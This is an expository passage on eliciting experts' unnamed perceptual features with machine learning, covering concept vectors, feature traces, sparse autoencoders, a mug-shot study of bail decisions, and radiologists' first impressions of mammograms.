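How human-like a system appears also depends on the measure. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioning systems on the same data and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people. Two systems wrote captions with a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and two used an older design called an LSTM. Agreement with human gaze was 81–89% of the agreement between people for the LSTM systems and 47–74% for the transformers. But when the task changed, the LSTM systems shifted their attention less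 than people did, and the transformers shifted theirs more.

Christian and colleagues also cite a finding that the attention of vision transformers resembles human gaze after self-supervised training, which uses pictures without labels, but not after training to classify pictures. Training for classification might therefore partly explain the trend that Fel and colleagues found, although their 84 networks included a few self-supervised ones.

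Where one person looks is a weak guide to where another will look. In the study by Christian and colleagues, the gaze of two people viewing the same picture had a correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.27. Averaging over many viewers gives a steadier map, but the average mostly reflects shared habits. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) examined four networks trained on recorded human attention and found that distance from the centre of the picture drove their maps, because people look near the middle of almost any image. These networks also produce the same map for every viewer, so the map can't show when a specialist attends to something that other people ignore.

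### Where a feature is, and what it is

Even a perfect map of an expert's attention shows only where a feature is. Biederman and Shiffrar could not tell from Heimer Carlson's circles that the shape of the bump was what mattered. A system trained to attend inside the circles could use the bump's colour, size or shine instead. If one of these also predicts the sex of the chicks in the training pictures, training with the labels and circles won't correct the mistake. Similarly, a system trained on X-rays with the collapsed lung marked could still use the drain if it lies across the marked area.

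*Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise* describes visual expertise as knowing where to attend and knowing what to do with the information found there. Each is hard to learn without the other, because a learner has to find the right places to learn how to use them, but has to know how to use them to recognize which places are right. An attention map helps a learner know where to attend, which may be enough if the learner can work out the rest from labels, as the MIT volunteers apparently did.

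Some features have no location that a person could circle. For example, a radiologist may notice that one lung looks slightly different from the other. The radiologist's attention map would then cover most of the chest and rule out very little. Systems trained on radiologists' gaze have the same limitation.

### Finding a direction from examples

Examples can convey what a map leaves out. An expert who cannot describe a feature may still be able to sort photographs by whether they have it. A concept vector is the direction in a system's representation that leads from the photographs without the feature to those with it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, a method for testing whether such a direction affects the answers of a system that has already been trained.

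Suppose a system represents each photograph of a chick by two numbers, a and b. a increases with how far the bump bulges and b with how bright the photograph is, but nobody knows this.

1. The sexer picks two photographs with the bulge, whose representations are (4, 1) and (4, 3), and two without it, (1, 1) and (1, 3).
2. The averages of the two piles are (4, 2) and (1, 2).
3. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 0). Dividing by its length, 3, gives the concept vector (1, 0).
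4. The researcher checks how the system's score for "male" changes in this direction. If the score is 2a + 0.5b, moving one unit along (1, 0) raises it by 2, so the system relies on the bulge.

The number in step 4 is the dot product of the concept vector with the score's gradient, (2, 0.5), which lists how fast the score rises with a and with b. TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate the piles and takes the direction at right angles to its boundary, which in this example is also (1, 0). In a real network the gradient changes from one photograph to the next, so researchers report how often the dot product is positive. If it is positive for 80 out of 100 photographs of males, the TCAV score is 0.8. Even two random piles give some direction, so a researcher should also check that random piles don't produce TCAV scores as high.

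The result depends on the photographs without the feature as much as on those with it. Suppose the sexer had kept the same photographs with the bulge but taken the second pile from a darker set, with representations (1, −3) and (1, −1). The second pile's average would be (1, −2), the difference between the piles would be (3, 4), and the concept vector would be (0.6, 0.8), which reflects brightness more than the bulge. For a system that ignores the bulge and has a score of 2b, the original concept vector correctly gives a dot product of 0. The new one gives 1.6, and a researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that the system relies on the bulge.

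The contrast matters for named concepts too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains TCAV with the example of testing whether the concept "woman" affected the answer of a system that recognises doctors. If the "not woman" examples are photographs of men, the vector should separate women from men, but if they are landscapes, it may mostly separate people from scenery. In that case, finding that the vector raises the score for "doctor" would be little evidence that sex affected the answer.

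Concept vectors suit unnamed features in one respect, because the expert only has to sort photographs and can do so after the system is trained. But the expert must sort by the feature and not by the final verdict. A chick sexer who knows only that some chicks "look male" will produce a pile of photographs of males and a pile of females, and the resulting vector will contain everything that distinguishes the two piles. Choosing photographs that match on all the features people can name would reduce this problem.

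A concept vector also can't add a feature that the system's representation lacks. If two photographs differ in the bulge but have the same representation, no concept vector can separate them. When the representation is good enough, a concept vector has practical uses, such as helping pathologists search for similar tissue. Researchers have used a related method to teach language models new words from examples.

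### Moving a robot from more of a feature to less

Two piles show whether a feature is present, but many features come in degrees. Andreea Bobu and colleagues, who later developed the similarity questions for robots, introduced feature traces to capture these degrees in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). A feature trace is a demonstration in which a person moves the robot through states s₀, s₁, …, s_n so that the feature steadily decreases. By default, the method assumes that the feature's value φ is about 1 at the start and about 0 at the end.

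For the robot carrying coffee, a person could start with the cup directly above the laptop and push the arm away until the laptop is no longer at risk. The robot asks for traces like this when someone corrects its movement and none of its existing features can explain the correction.

The trace doesn't give the feature's value at each point along the way, only the order of the values. A standard way to train a network on an order is to turn it into pairs:

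P(s ≻ s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

Here P(s ≻ s′) is the network's probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′. The sum covers every pair in which s comes before s′ in a trace. If the network gives the earlier state a value of 0.8 and the later one 0.3, P is 0.62 and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If the values are swapped, P is 0.38 and the pair adds 0.97. Training therefore pushes the values into the order the person demonstrated. A trace of 11 states contains 55 such pairs, so a single movement of the arm provides much more information than a single label.

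*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method to the case where the person first teaches all the features, one at a time, and then demonstrates the whole task. It also tested the method with users on a simulated seven-joint robot arm. It reports that learning features from traces can reduce the data needed to learn a reward function and make that function work better in new situations.

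Bobu and colleagues consider it fair to assume that people know which feature they are demonstrating, because these people have just made a correction and know what it was for. The assumption would not be fair for people like the MIT volunteers, who did not know what they had learned.

A trace, like a label, can also be ambiguous. If the person lifts the robot's arm while moving it away from the laptop, closeness to the laptop and closeness to the table both decrease, so the trace fits either feature equally well. A second trace at a constant height would separate the two. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could train several networks on the same traces and ask for new ones that start where the networks disagree. This is much like asking people to label the photographs on which two classifiers disagree.

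Nobody can adjust a patient's scan from more abnormal to less, but a radiologist could arrange existing scans from most to least worrying. The same loss would apply. As with the two piles, the order would reflect the radiologist's overall judgment unless the scans differed in only one respect.

### Marking what belongs to a concept

Hospital records and similar tables are harder to judge at a glance than photographs. A table may have a thousand columns, each counting how often a patient received one diagnosis, drug or procedure, while the doctor thinks in broader concepts such as anxiety. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) ask the user to mark which columns belong to each concept, rather than which patients have it. They cite a 2006 study in which people judged a column in a fraction of the time they needed to judge a whole example.

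The resulting system is a simple concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then derives its answer from them. Concept j is present in a record if at least one of its columns has an entry:

c_j = 1 if Σᵢ A_ij xᵢ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

Here xᵢ is the count in column i, and A_ij is 1 if the user has assigned column i to concept j and 0 if not. The answer then comes from a weighted sum of the concepts.

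The user starts by naming each concept and giving it one column, such as the diagnosis "generalised anxiety". The program then proposes further columns for the user to accept or reject. To choose each one, it finds the 5% of remaining columns that would make the final predictions most accurate. It then proposes the one the user seems most likely to accept, because it tends to occur in the same records as columns the user has already accepted.

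Each step corrects a weakness of the other. If the program used only accuracy, it might propose "other insomnia" for the anxiety concept, because insomnia and anxiety can have similar effects on the outcome. If it used only which columns occur together, it could miss part of a concept, because type 1 and type 2 diabetes, for example, belong to one concept but occur in different patients.

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on two tasks. The first was to predict from a restaurant review whether its rating was good or bad. The second was to predict from the records of a patient with depression whether a doctor would prescribe an atypical antipsychotic within a year of the first antidepressant. They wrote the correct concept definitions themselves and allowed ten proposals per concept. Concept accuracy in the table is how often a method agreed with these definitions about whether a concept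 was present.

| Method | Concept accuracy, restaurants | Concept accuracy, patients | Final accuracy, restaurants | Final accuracy, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User marks columns | 71% | 78% | 78% | 61% |
| User labels whole records | 61% | 60% | 75% | 58% |
| User guides a topic model | 60% | 65% | 81% | 61% |
| Random forest without concepts | – | – | 94% | 67% |

Marking columns recovered the intended concepts best, but every method that used concepts predicted prescriptions less accurately than the random forest, a standard method that uses all the columns directly. None of the methods' predictions were very accurate, given that guessing would score 50%.

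The user in these tests was a program that accepted every column on the researchers' list and rejected all others. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that a real person might accept a column that seems to fit but makes the concept worse. Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest this would happen fairly often, since people are good at judging what sounds plausible.

The user has to name each concept at the start, so the method cannot find a feature that nobody has named. It is more useful when a word exists but doesn't specify what it covers, as with the chick sexers' "round". A psychiatrist may be unable to list every drug that points to anxiety but will recognise alprazolam when the program proposes it. This depends on each column of data meaning something on its own. A single pixel doesn't, so for images the method would have to work with larger parts that a person could recognise.

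## Can a machine find the feature first and people name it afterwards?

A person who has never noticed a feature cannot look at it, mark it or sort examples by it. A system trained to predict that person's judgments may still learn the feature from the data, and researchers can then look for it in the system and ask other people what it is.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, tried this with judges' decisions. In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected data on 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed a little under a quarter of defendants. The researchers trained a neural network to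 predict the judge's decision from the pixels of the mug shot alone.

The quarter of defendants with the highest predictions went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, while the difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points. Given one jailed and one released defendant chosen at random, the network gave the jailed one the higher prediction 62.5% of the time. A model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and sex did so 78.0% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the face alone accounted for 12.5 of the 28 points above chance, or 45%. By another common measure, its share was 27%.

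Some of what the network found was already known. Sex alone explained 19.5% of the variation in its predictions. This rose to 22.3% after adding age, race, skin tone, four traits that psychologists had linked to faces (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness) and people's guesses. To collect the guesses, Ludwig and Mullainathan showed participants pairs of real mug shots matched on sex, race and age, and asked which defendant the judge had jailed. Participants earned money for right answers and got feedback after every pair, but were right only 51.4% of the time. The guesses are a useful control because they should reflect anything people can recognise in a face, including things they can't put into words.

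When the researchers took all the known features into account, the network's predictions remained almost as closely linked to the judges' decisions as before (the coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.62). Some of the other 78% of the variation therefore came from something else in the mug shots that predicted who went to jail.

### Pairs of faces that differ in the prediction

A saliency map would not have helped much in identifying the feature. When Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face, because almost every part of a face changes with age. Even a precise map would not have shown how the feature has to change to alter the prediction.

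Comparing real faces is not much better. Suppose faces vary in 100 independent yes-or-no features and judges respond to only one. A jailed defendant and a released one will differ in about 50 features, so someone who names a difference will almost certainly name an irrelevant one.

The researchers therefore made counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one input that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. They first trained a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a face. During training, a second network tried to tell the generator's pictures from real mug shots, and each network improved by competing with the other. The researchers then took a random artificial face and changed its list in hundreds of small steps. In outline, each step is

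zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + η ∇m(G(zₜ))

Here G(z) is the face the generator produces from z, m is the predicted chance of jail, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇m lists how fast the prediction rises with each number in z. Suppose z has only two numbers, one for stubble and one for the tilt of the head. If the prediction rises by two percentage points per unit of stubble and doesn't depend on tilt, the gradient is (0.02, 0), so the steps add stubble and don't change the tilt. In one example, the steps raised the predicted chance of jail from 13% to 41%.

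If the prediction also depended on messy hair, the hair would change along with the stubble. The two images in such a pair are made to get different predictions, so they differ in a single feature only if the prediction depends on a single feature. Otherwise, people looking at them have to separate the features themselves.

Changing the pixels directly would be simpler, but the resulting pictures no longer look like faces. Using a generator keeps the faces realistic, but the pairs can then show only features that the generator has learned to produce.

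Ludwig and Mullainathan tested the method on age before applying it to the judges. Participants picked the older face of a pair 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. The researchers then showed 54 people 50 pairs each that differed in the predicted chance of jail, again with payment and feedback. Accuracy was close to chance at first but rose quickly, reaching 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person was, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy".

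### Were people reading grooming into the pictures?

People can find a meaning in almost any picture. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare this danger to a Rorschach test, in which people report what they see in an inkblot. If the researchers themselves had looked at the pairs of pictures and named grooming as the feature, nobody could have told whether the idea came from the pictures or from their imaginations.

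They therefore left the naming to participants who had not worked on the research. Three assistants who did not know the findings sorted the answers into categories, and an answer counted only if at least two of them agreed on its category. The names people gave did not depend much on which pairs they saw. Among participants who saw mostly different pairs from someone who named grooming, 31% also named it, compared with 35% of all participants in that analysis.

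However, many people might agree on stubble and untidy hair even if these had nothing to do with the prediction, because both are easy to notice and name. A separate group of 343 people therefore rated more than 32,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. When a face's rating was one standard deviation higher, the network's predicted chance of jail was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. There would have been no such relationship if the original participants had only imagined the difference.

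These ratings also test whether other people can apply the name "well-groomed". Two people's ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for age and 0.77 for skin tone, so the word is loose, like the chick sexers' "round". For the faces used in their main results, the researchers averaged about 11 ratings per picture, which makes up for much of this disagreement.

### Holding grooming constant

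Grooming explained only a small part of the predictions, so Ludwig and Mullainathan ran the procedure again to find another feature. They matched each jailed defendant in the training data with a released one who had the same level of grooming and a similar skin tone. Grooming no longer predicts the decision in the matched data, so a new network trained on them gains little from using it. Holding grooming constant while changing a face would have been impractical, because it required a human rating at each of hundreds of steps, and a computer's estimates of grooming were too inaccurate to replace those ratings.

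The new pairs looked different, although a few still seemed to differ slightly in grooming. About 22% of the descriptions from 52 new participants referred to how heavy or full the face was. Independent ratings again confirmed that this feature was related to the original network's predictions.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted chance of jail per standard deviation | −1.7 points | −2.2 points |
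| Difference in actual jailing between the highest and lowest quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |

Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. Each difference is larger than the difference in jailing rates between violent and nonviolent arrests. The researchers left another 19,009 arrests unexamined until the journal had accepted the paper, and the main findings were similar in those arrests.

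The evidence is better for heavy faces than for grooming. When the researchers accounted for the known features and both new ones together, the link between heavy faces and judges' decisions hardly changed. The link with grooming fell by half and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This would be expected if grooming overlaps with traits such as competence, which people also rate from the face.

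All the named features together, including the two new ones, explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that further rounds could find more, but that they do not know how many rounds are possible, because each one adds a feature on which the jailed and released defendants have to match. They also concede that the procedure cannot produce a concept that people do not yet understand, because people have to supply the names.

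### Do judges rely on a feature they have never noticed?

Ludwig and Mullainathan claim that people, including experts, did not know about these features even tacitly. To check this, they questioned 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked how judges decide, the staff mentioned criminal records and misunderstandings of the law, but nothing about appearance except race. After they guessed which defendants in pairs of real mug shots had gone to jail, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

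The guesses explained the judges' decisions about as well as the network's predictions did (1.65% of the variation, compared with 1.66%). Together, the guesses and predictions explained 3.38%, about the sum of the two, so they accounted for almost entirely different parts of the variation. The staff had apparently learned to recognise something in the faces that the network had not, and a method that starts from a trained system can only reveal features that the system has learned. The estimates are imprecise, though, because they come from only 15 people and 360 guesses.

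This is reasonable evidence that the staff did not know that grooming and heavy faces matter to judges. It is weaker evidence about the judges themselves. Like Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers, they may respond to a feature without noticing that they do, and without being able to predict its effect on anyone.

But "relying on" a feature can also mean that it helps people do the task well. A radiologist relies on the look of a scan because it helps to find disease, and would presumably want a system to use it too. A judge who learned that a tidy beard had kept someone out of jail might want to stop using it, so showing that judges use a feature doesn't settle whether a system should copy it. Among released defendants, the mug-shot prediction was related to later arrests, but only about half as strongly as it would be if judges used the face purely as a sign of risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan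 tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. They add that police decide whom to arrest and may be biased by faces themselves, and that nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

The judges may be responding to something they hear in court from lawyers, police or relatives that is related to how the defendant looks, rather than to grooming or heavy faces. The researchers report that the two features do not seem to be mere proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which people acted as judges, using criminal records and mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less groomed or heavy-faced. These people were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions. Because the alterations were random, they probably caused the difference, which makes it more plausible that the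 features also influence judges. But the participants were not judges, and nobody actually went to jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the evidence on causation only suggestive.

### Rewriting a representation as separate features

Making pairs reveals one or two features per round. A sparse autoencoder is a network meant to find all of a system's features at once. It rewrites the system's representation as a few active features from a large learned set.

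It would be easier to inspect the numbers in the representation one by one, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. According to a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, networks learn more features than they have numbers and store them as overlapping directions. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and the system encodes a bird as (1, 0), water as (0, 1) and snow as (−1, −1). The first number is then high for birds and low for snow, so it has no single meaning. A sparse autoencoder could rewrite the two numbers as three features:

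| Photograph | Representation | Bird | Water | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird on water | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In general, the autoencoder turns a representation a into a list of features h, and then tries to reconstruct a from h:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_Dᵀh + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, â is the reconstruction, and the W and b terms are numbers that training adjusts. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the inputs:

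‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a weight λ, which favours lists in which most features are 0. In the example, the encoder multiplies the representation by (1, 0) to get the bird feature, by (0, 1) for water and by (−½, −½) for snow, and then applies ReLU.

The reconstruction can fail when overlapping features occur together. A bird in snow would have the representation (1, 0) + (−1, −1), which equals (0, −1). The encoder in the example would give 0 for the bird and ½ for the snow, so the reconstruction would leave out the bird.

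A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody has thought of because, unlike a concept vector, it does not need anyone to sort examples beforehand. But it cannot find a feature that the system has not learned. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for features in people's preferences between texts.

### Letting a language model choose the names

The autoencoder's features have numbers instead of names, and there may be thousands of them. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a group from MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, had a language model that can also process pictures (GPT-4.1) name them. They then used the names to build a concept bottleneck model. Their method has four steps:

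1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the representations of an existing image classifier, and discard features that are almost never active.
2. For each remaining feature, GPT-4.1 receives ten pictures in which the feature is strongly active, with the relevant area highlighted, and ten in which it is inactive. It then proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 pictures.
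4. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the classifier's representation, and a weighted sum of the predicted concepts gives the answer.

Ten pictures can fit several names, just as labels can fit several rules. If all ten show cows on grass, the feature could be the cows or the grass. De Santis and colleagues therefore choose half of the inactive pictures for being the most similar to the active ones, such as other animals on grass. They still treat each name as a hypothesis, so they train the new layer on GPT-4.1's marks instead of using the autoencoder's features directly. The final model therefore uses each concept as GPT-4.1 applies it, and may lose whatever part of the original feature the name left out. It may keep some of that part, because GPT-4.1 is also given 25 example pictures when it marks the others.

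The researchers compared the resulting models with ones whose concepts came from elsewhere, such as a language model's general knowledge. For a fair comparison, they limited each model so that about five concepts, on average, accounted for at least 95% of a decision. The table gives each model's accuracy:

| Model | Bird species | Skin lesions | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
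| Concepts from the classifier's own features | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Best of the other concept models | 69.1% | 64.6% | 62.2% |

Concepts that the classifier had already learned were more useful than concepts chosen in advance. For the skin lesions, some of the concepts that a language model had suggested in advance, such as "warm to the touch", were not visible in a picture. With the new method, naming a feature and marking its pictures cost only about 16 cents, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts in the everyday photographs. But all the concept models lost accuracy, most of all for skin lesions. De Santis acknowledges in Engineers Ireland that uninterpretable models still perform better.

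Higher accuracy doesn't show that the names are right. De Santis and colleagues replaced the names with random words and retrained the models. With three to five concepts per decision, the real names did better, though the random words still did far better than guessing. With ten or more, the random words did about as well as the real names. A large enough set of arbitrary measurements lets the final step recover most of the original representation, whatever the measurements are called, a problem known as information leakage.

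The new layer predicted GPT-4.1's marks fairly well, especially for birds. However, GPT-4.1 both proposed the names and made the marks, whereas Ludwig and Mullainathan used different people for the two jobs. A language model can also misinterpret a picture. Some of the names for features of ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because highlighting the skin around the mole slightly changed how that skin looked and GPT-4.1 gave the change too much weight.

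*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method that adds a filter. A language model scores each named concept, and the method drops those that are hard to identify by eye, don't help tell the classes apart, or describe a shortcut such as the background. This makes the explanations easier to read and could remove some mistakes. But a feature that is hard to describe is likely to get a poor name and a low score, so the filter would tend to remove the features that are hardest to elicit.

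### Can people name these features?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested people instead of a language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision systems and chose about 6,000 features that mattered to the systems' decisions. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs in which it was strongly active, maps of where it was active, and an artificial picture made to activate it as much as possible. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed checks of attention and understanding.

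Earlier studies showed people examples with and without a feature, then asked which of two new pictures contained it. Colin and colleagues found that people could choose correctly without understanding the feature. When the researchers replaced the examples of the feature with nearly uninformative pictures, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one system and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong picture. People can't use this strategy when they have to click on a location or write a description, because there are no options to eliminate.

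Two of the six systems had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of data and serve as a basis for many tasks. The larger of the two systems trained on labels matches the foundation models in size, so it is the one to compare them with.

| System | Where: location score | What: fit of description | What: agreement between people | Confidence |
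|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Trained on labels, size-matched | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

A location score of 50 is expected by chance. Fit is a separate program's measure of how closely a description matches the photographs. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, with 0.19 expected by chance. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

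People could usually say something relevant about a feature, but every foundation model scored below the size-matched system on all three measures. Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had understood a feature. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though these scored lowest for location and agreement and second-lowest for fit. Someone who confidently proposes a name may therefore be wrong, which is another reason to have others test it.

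Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may perform well partly because they have developed effective features that people cannot easily understand. But performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable a system's features were. The best predictor was how concentrated the features were, as people understood features better when they were active in one small area than when they were spread across the picture. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, had a much higher location score than DINOv2. Systems that matched people's broad similarity judgments in THINGS also had more interpretable features. It made no clear difference whether a system used the same parts of a picture as people did, which fits the earlier point that knowing where a feature is reveals little about what it is. All of these correlations are uncertain because they come from only six systems.

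The method has two weaknesses as a measure of what can be named. First, the program that scored the descriptions was a version of CLIP, one of the systems tested, and it may give a low score to a good description of an unusual feature. However, six alternative programs gave broadly similar results. Second, the autoencoders' features depend partly on chance. When Colin and colleagues retrained each autoencoder from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in the new set. Leaving out the unmatched features hardly changed the location scores, though.

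The participants were also members of the public looking at everyday photographs. A pathologist might immediately recognise a feature of a tissue sample that would mean nothing to a layperson. But expertise may help less when a feature is spread out, so the features that are hardest to circle may also be the hardest to name after a machine has found them.

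## How far can the features doctors see in medical images be elicited?

Medical images are well suited to the search for unnamed features. When a radiologist senses that a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is abnormal, the cause is usually in the pixels, so a system that receives the image also receives the feature. Researchers can also check the radiologist's impression without relying on another radiologist's opinion, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can show whether the woman had cancer. The impressions of pathologists, who examine the biopsied tissue under a microscope, are harder to check because their reading is usually the diagnosis.

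Doctors have names for some of what they see. BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms, has four categories of breast density, from fatty to extremely dense. Even these terms are fairly loose. When two radiologists rated the density of the same 120 pairs of breasts on a four-point scale, their ratings correlated at 0.56 for left breasts and 0.43 for right breasts.

The main obstacle is that only specialists can supply the judgments, and none of the experiments below had more than 53 doctors.

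### Half a second with a mammogram

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe told WBUR (2016) that some radiologists say they "just know it's bad" when an image comes up. Wolfe and his colleagues tested this in four experiments with 49 breast radiologists (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016, *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*). Each image appeared for half a second, followed in most of the experiments by an outline of the breast. The radiologists clicked where an abnormality was most likely to be and rated the image from 0 (clearly abnormal) to 100 (clearly normal). Half of the 120 cases showed cancer, but the researchers left out obvious signs such as bright white spots of calcium.

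They measured accuracy by d′, which allows for some people calling everything abnormal:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of abnormal images that a radiologist calls abnormal, F is the share of normal images that they call abnormal, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The radiologists scored about 1, the same as someone who calls 69% of the abnormal images and 31% of the normal ones abnormal.

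They could not say where the abnormality was. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed on it, compared with 18% expected from random clicks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Evans and colleagues tested whether several features that radiologists can name explained their performance. To test asymmetry between the breasts, they paired breasts from two different women. Performance fell but stayed above chance, as it did when radiologists saw only one breast. The ratings of abnormality also had a correlation of only 0.02 with other radiologists' ratings of breast density.

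The radiologists did better than chance even when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, or only small squares of tissue that contained no tumour, so lucky glimpses of the tumour don't fully explain their results. Their d′ for the squares was only 0.33 to 0.40, but each square showed about an eighth of a breast. If eight squares gave independent signals of equal strength, combining them would multiply d′ by √8, to between 0.93 and 1.13, roughly what the radiologists achieved with whole breasts.

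The signal was mostly in the fine detail. When the researchers blurred the images so that only coarse structure remained, d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26. Removing the coarse structure instead made no significant difference.

These results suggest that the radiologists were responding to a texture spread through the tissue of both breasts. An expert cannot circle such a feature, and neither of the obvious names fits it. Radiologists also seem to learn to see it, since non-experts performed at chance in an earlier study. The evidence that it has no name is indirect, though, because nobody asked the radiologists to describe what they had seen. Density is also harder to rule out for the healthy breasts than for the others, because a radiologist judging the healthy ones by density alone would have scored about as well.

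Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, used images from further back in time. They showed 23 readers 200 images of single breasts, 40 of each of five kinds, and compared each of the other kinds with the normal images. The table gives the median AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random image of that kind as more abnormal than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5.

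| Image | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Breast with cancer | 0.81 |
| Earlier image, with signs visible in hindsight | 0.65 |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other | 0.64 |
| Earlier image, with no visible sign | 0.555 |

The earlier images came from women whose mammograms doctors had reported as normal but who had cancer at a later screening. The last figure is barely above chance, but 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5, and the result did not depend on a few odd images. More viewing time doesn't seem to help much. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) found no consistent difference between half a second of viewing and unlimited viewing.

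### Putting the first impression into a model

A weak signal could still be useful if it adds to what doctors and computers already find. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, had 19 radiologists rate 60 cases twice, once after a half-second view and once after a normal inspection. Among the cancers, the correlation between a radiologist's two ratings was 0.01. Multiplying the two ratings together raised the radiologists' AUC by about 3% on average, so the radiologists had apparently not used all the information in their first impressions when they inspected the cases carefully.

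The researchers then combined the first impressions of 53 radiologists with the score from a program trained to detect breast cancer. On 80 cases, the program alone had an AUC of 0.79, the radiologists' average impression had 0.76, and the two combined had 0.88. But only 20 of the cases were cancers, and the uncertainty ranges for 0.79 and 0.88 overlap. When the researchers used one radiologist's impressions at a time, the program improved for 34 of the 53, and the average gain was under 3%.

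The average works better because individual impressions are unreliable. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* measured how well 39 radiologists agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and found only 0.31. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k readers whose agreement is r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.31 between individual readers, the average of 13 readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.85, and the average of 53 readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.96. No clinic could have 53 radiologists glance at every mammogram, so the feature would be more useful if a computer could detect it unaided.

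In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) used radiologists' first impressions of mammograms as labels. Thirteen readers, chosen because they had done well in an earlier experiment, each rated 4,191 mammograms after seeing each one for half a second. The researchers computed 130 measures of brightness and texture for each image and trained a model to distinguish the quarter with the highest average ratings from the quarter with the lowest. Its AUC was 0.79, but would probably have been lower if they had included the middle half.

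The most useful measures included the standard deviation of the brightness values and "cluster shade", which reflects how lopsided the distribution of neighbouring pairs of brightness values is. These terms are names of a sort for features that a computer can calculate exactly, but a trainee radiologist could hardly look for cluster shade in a mammogram.

A model that copies readers' first impressions will also copy their mistakes. Of the 1,048 mammograms that looked most abnormal to the readers, 162 came from women who did not have cancer and had a clear mammogram two years later.

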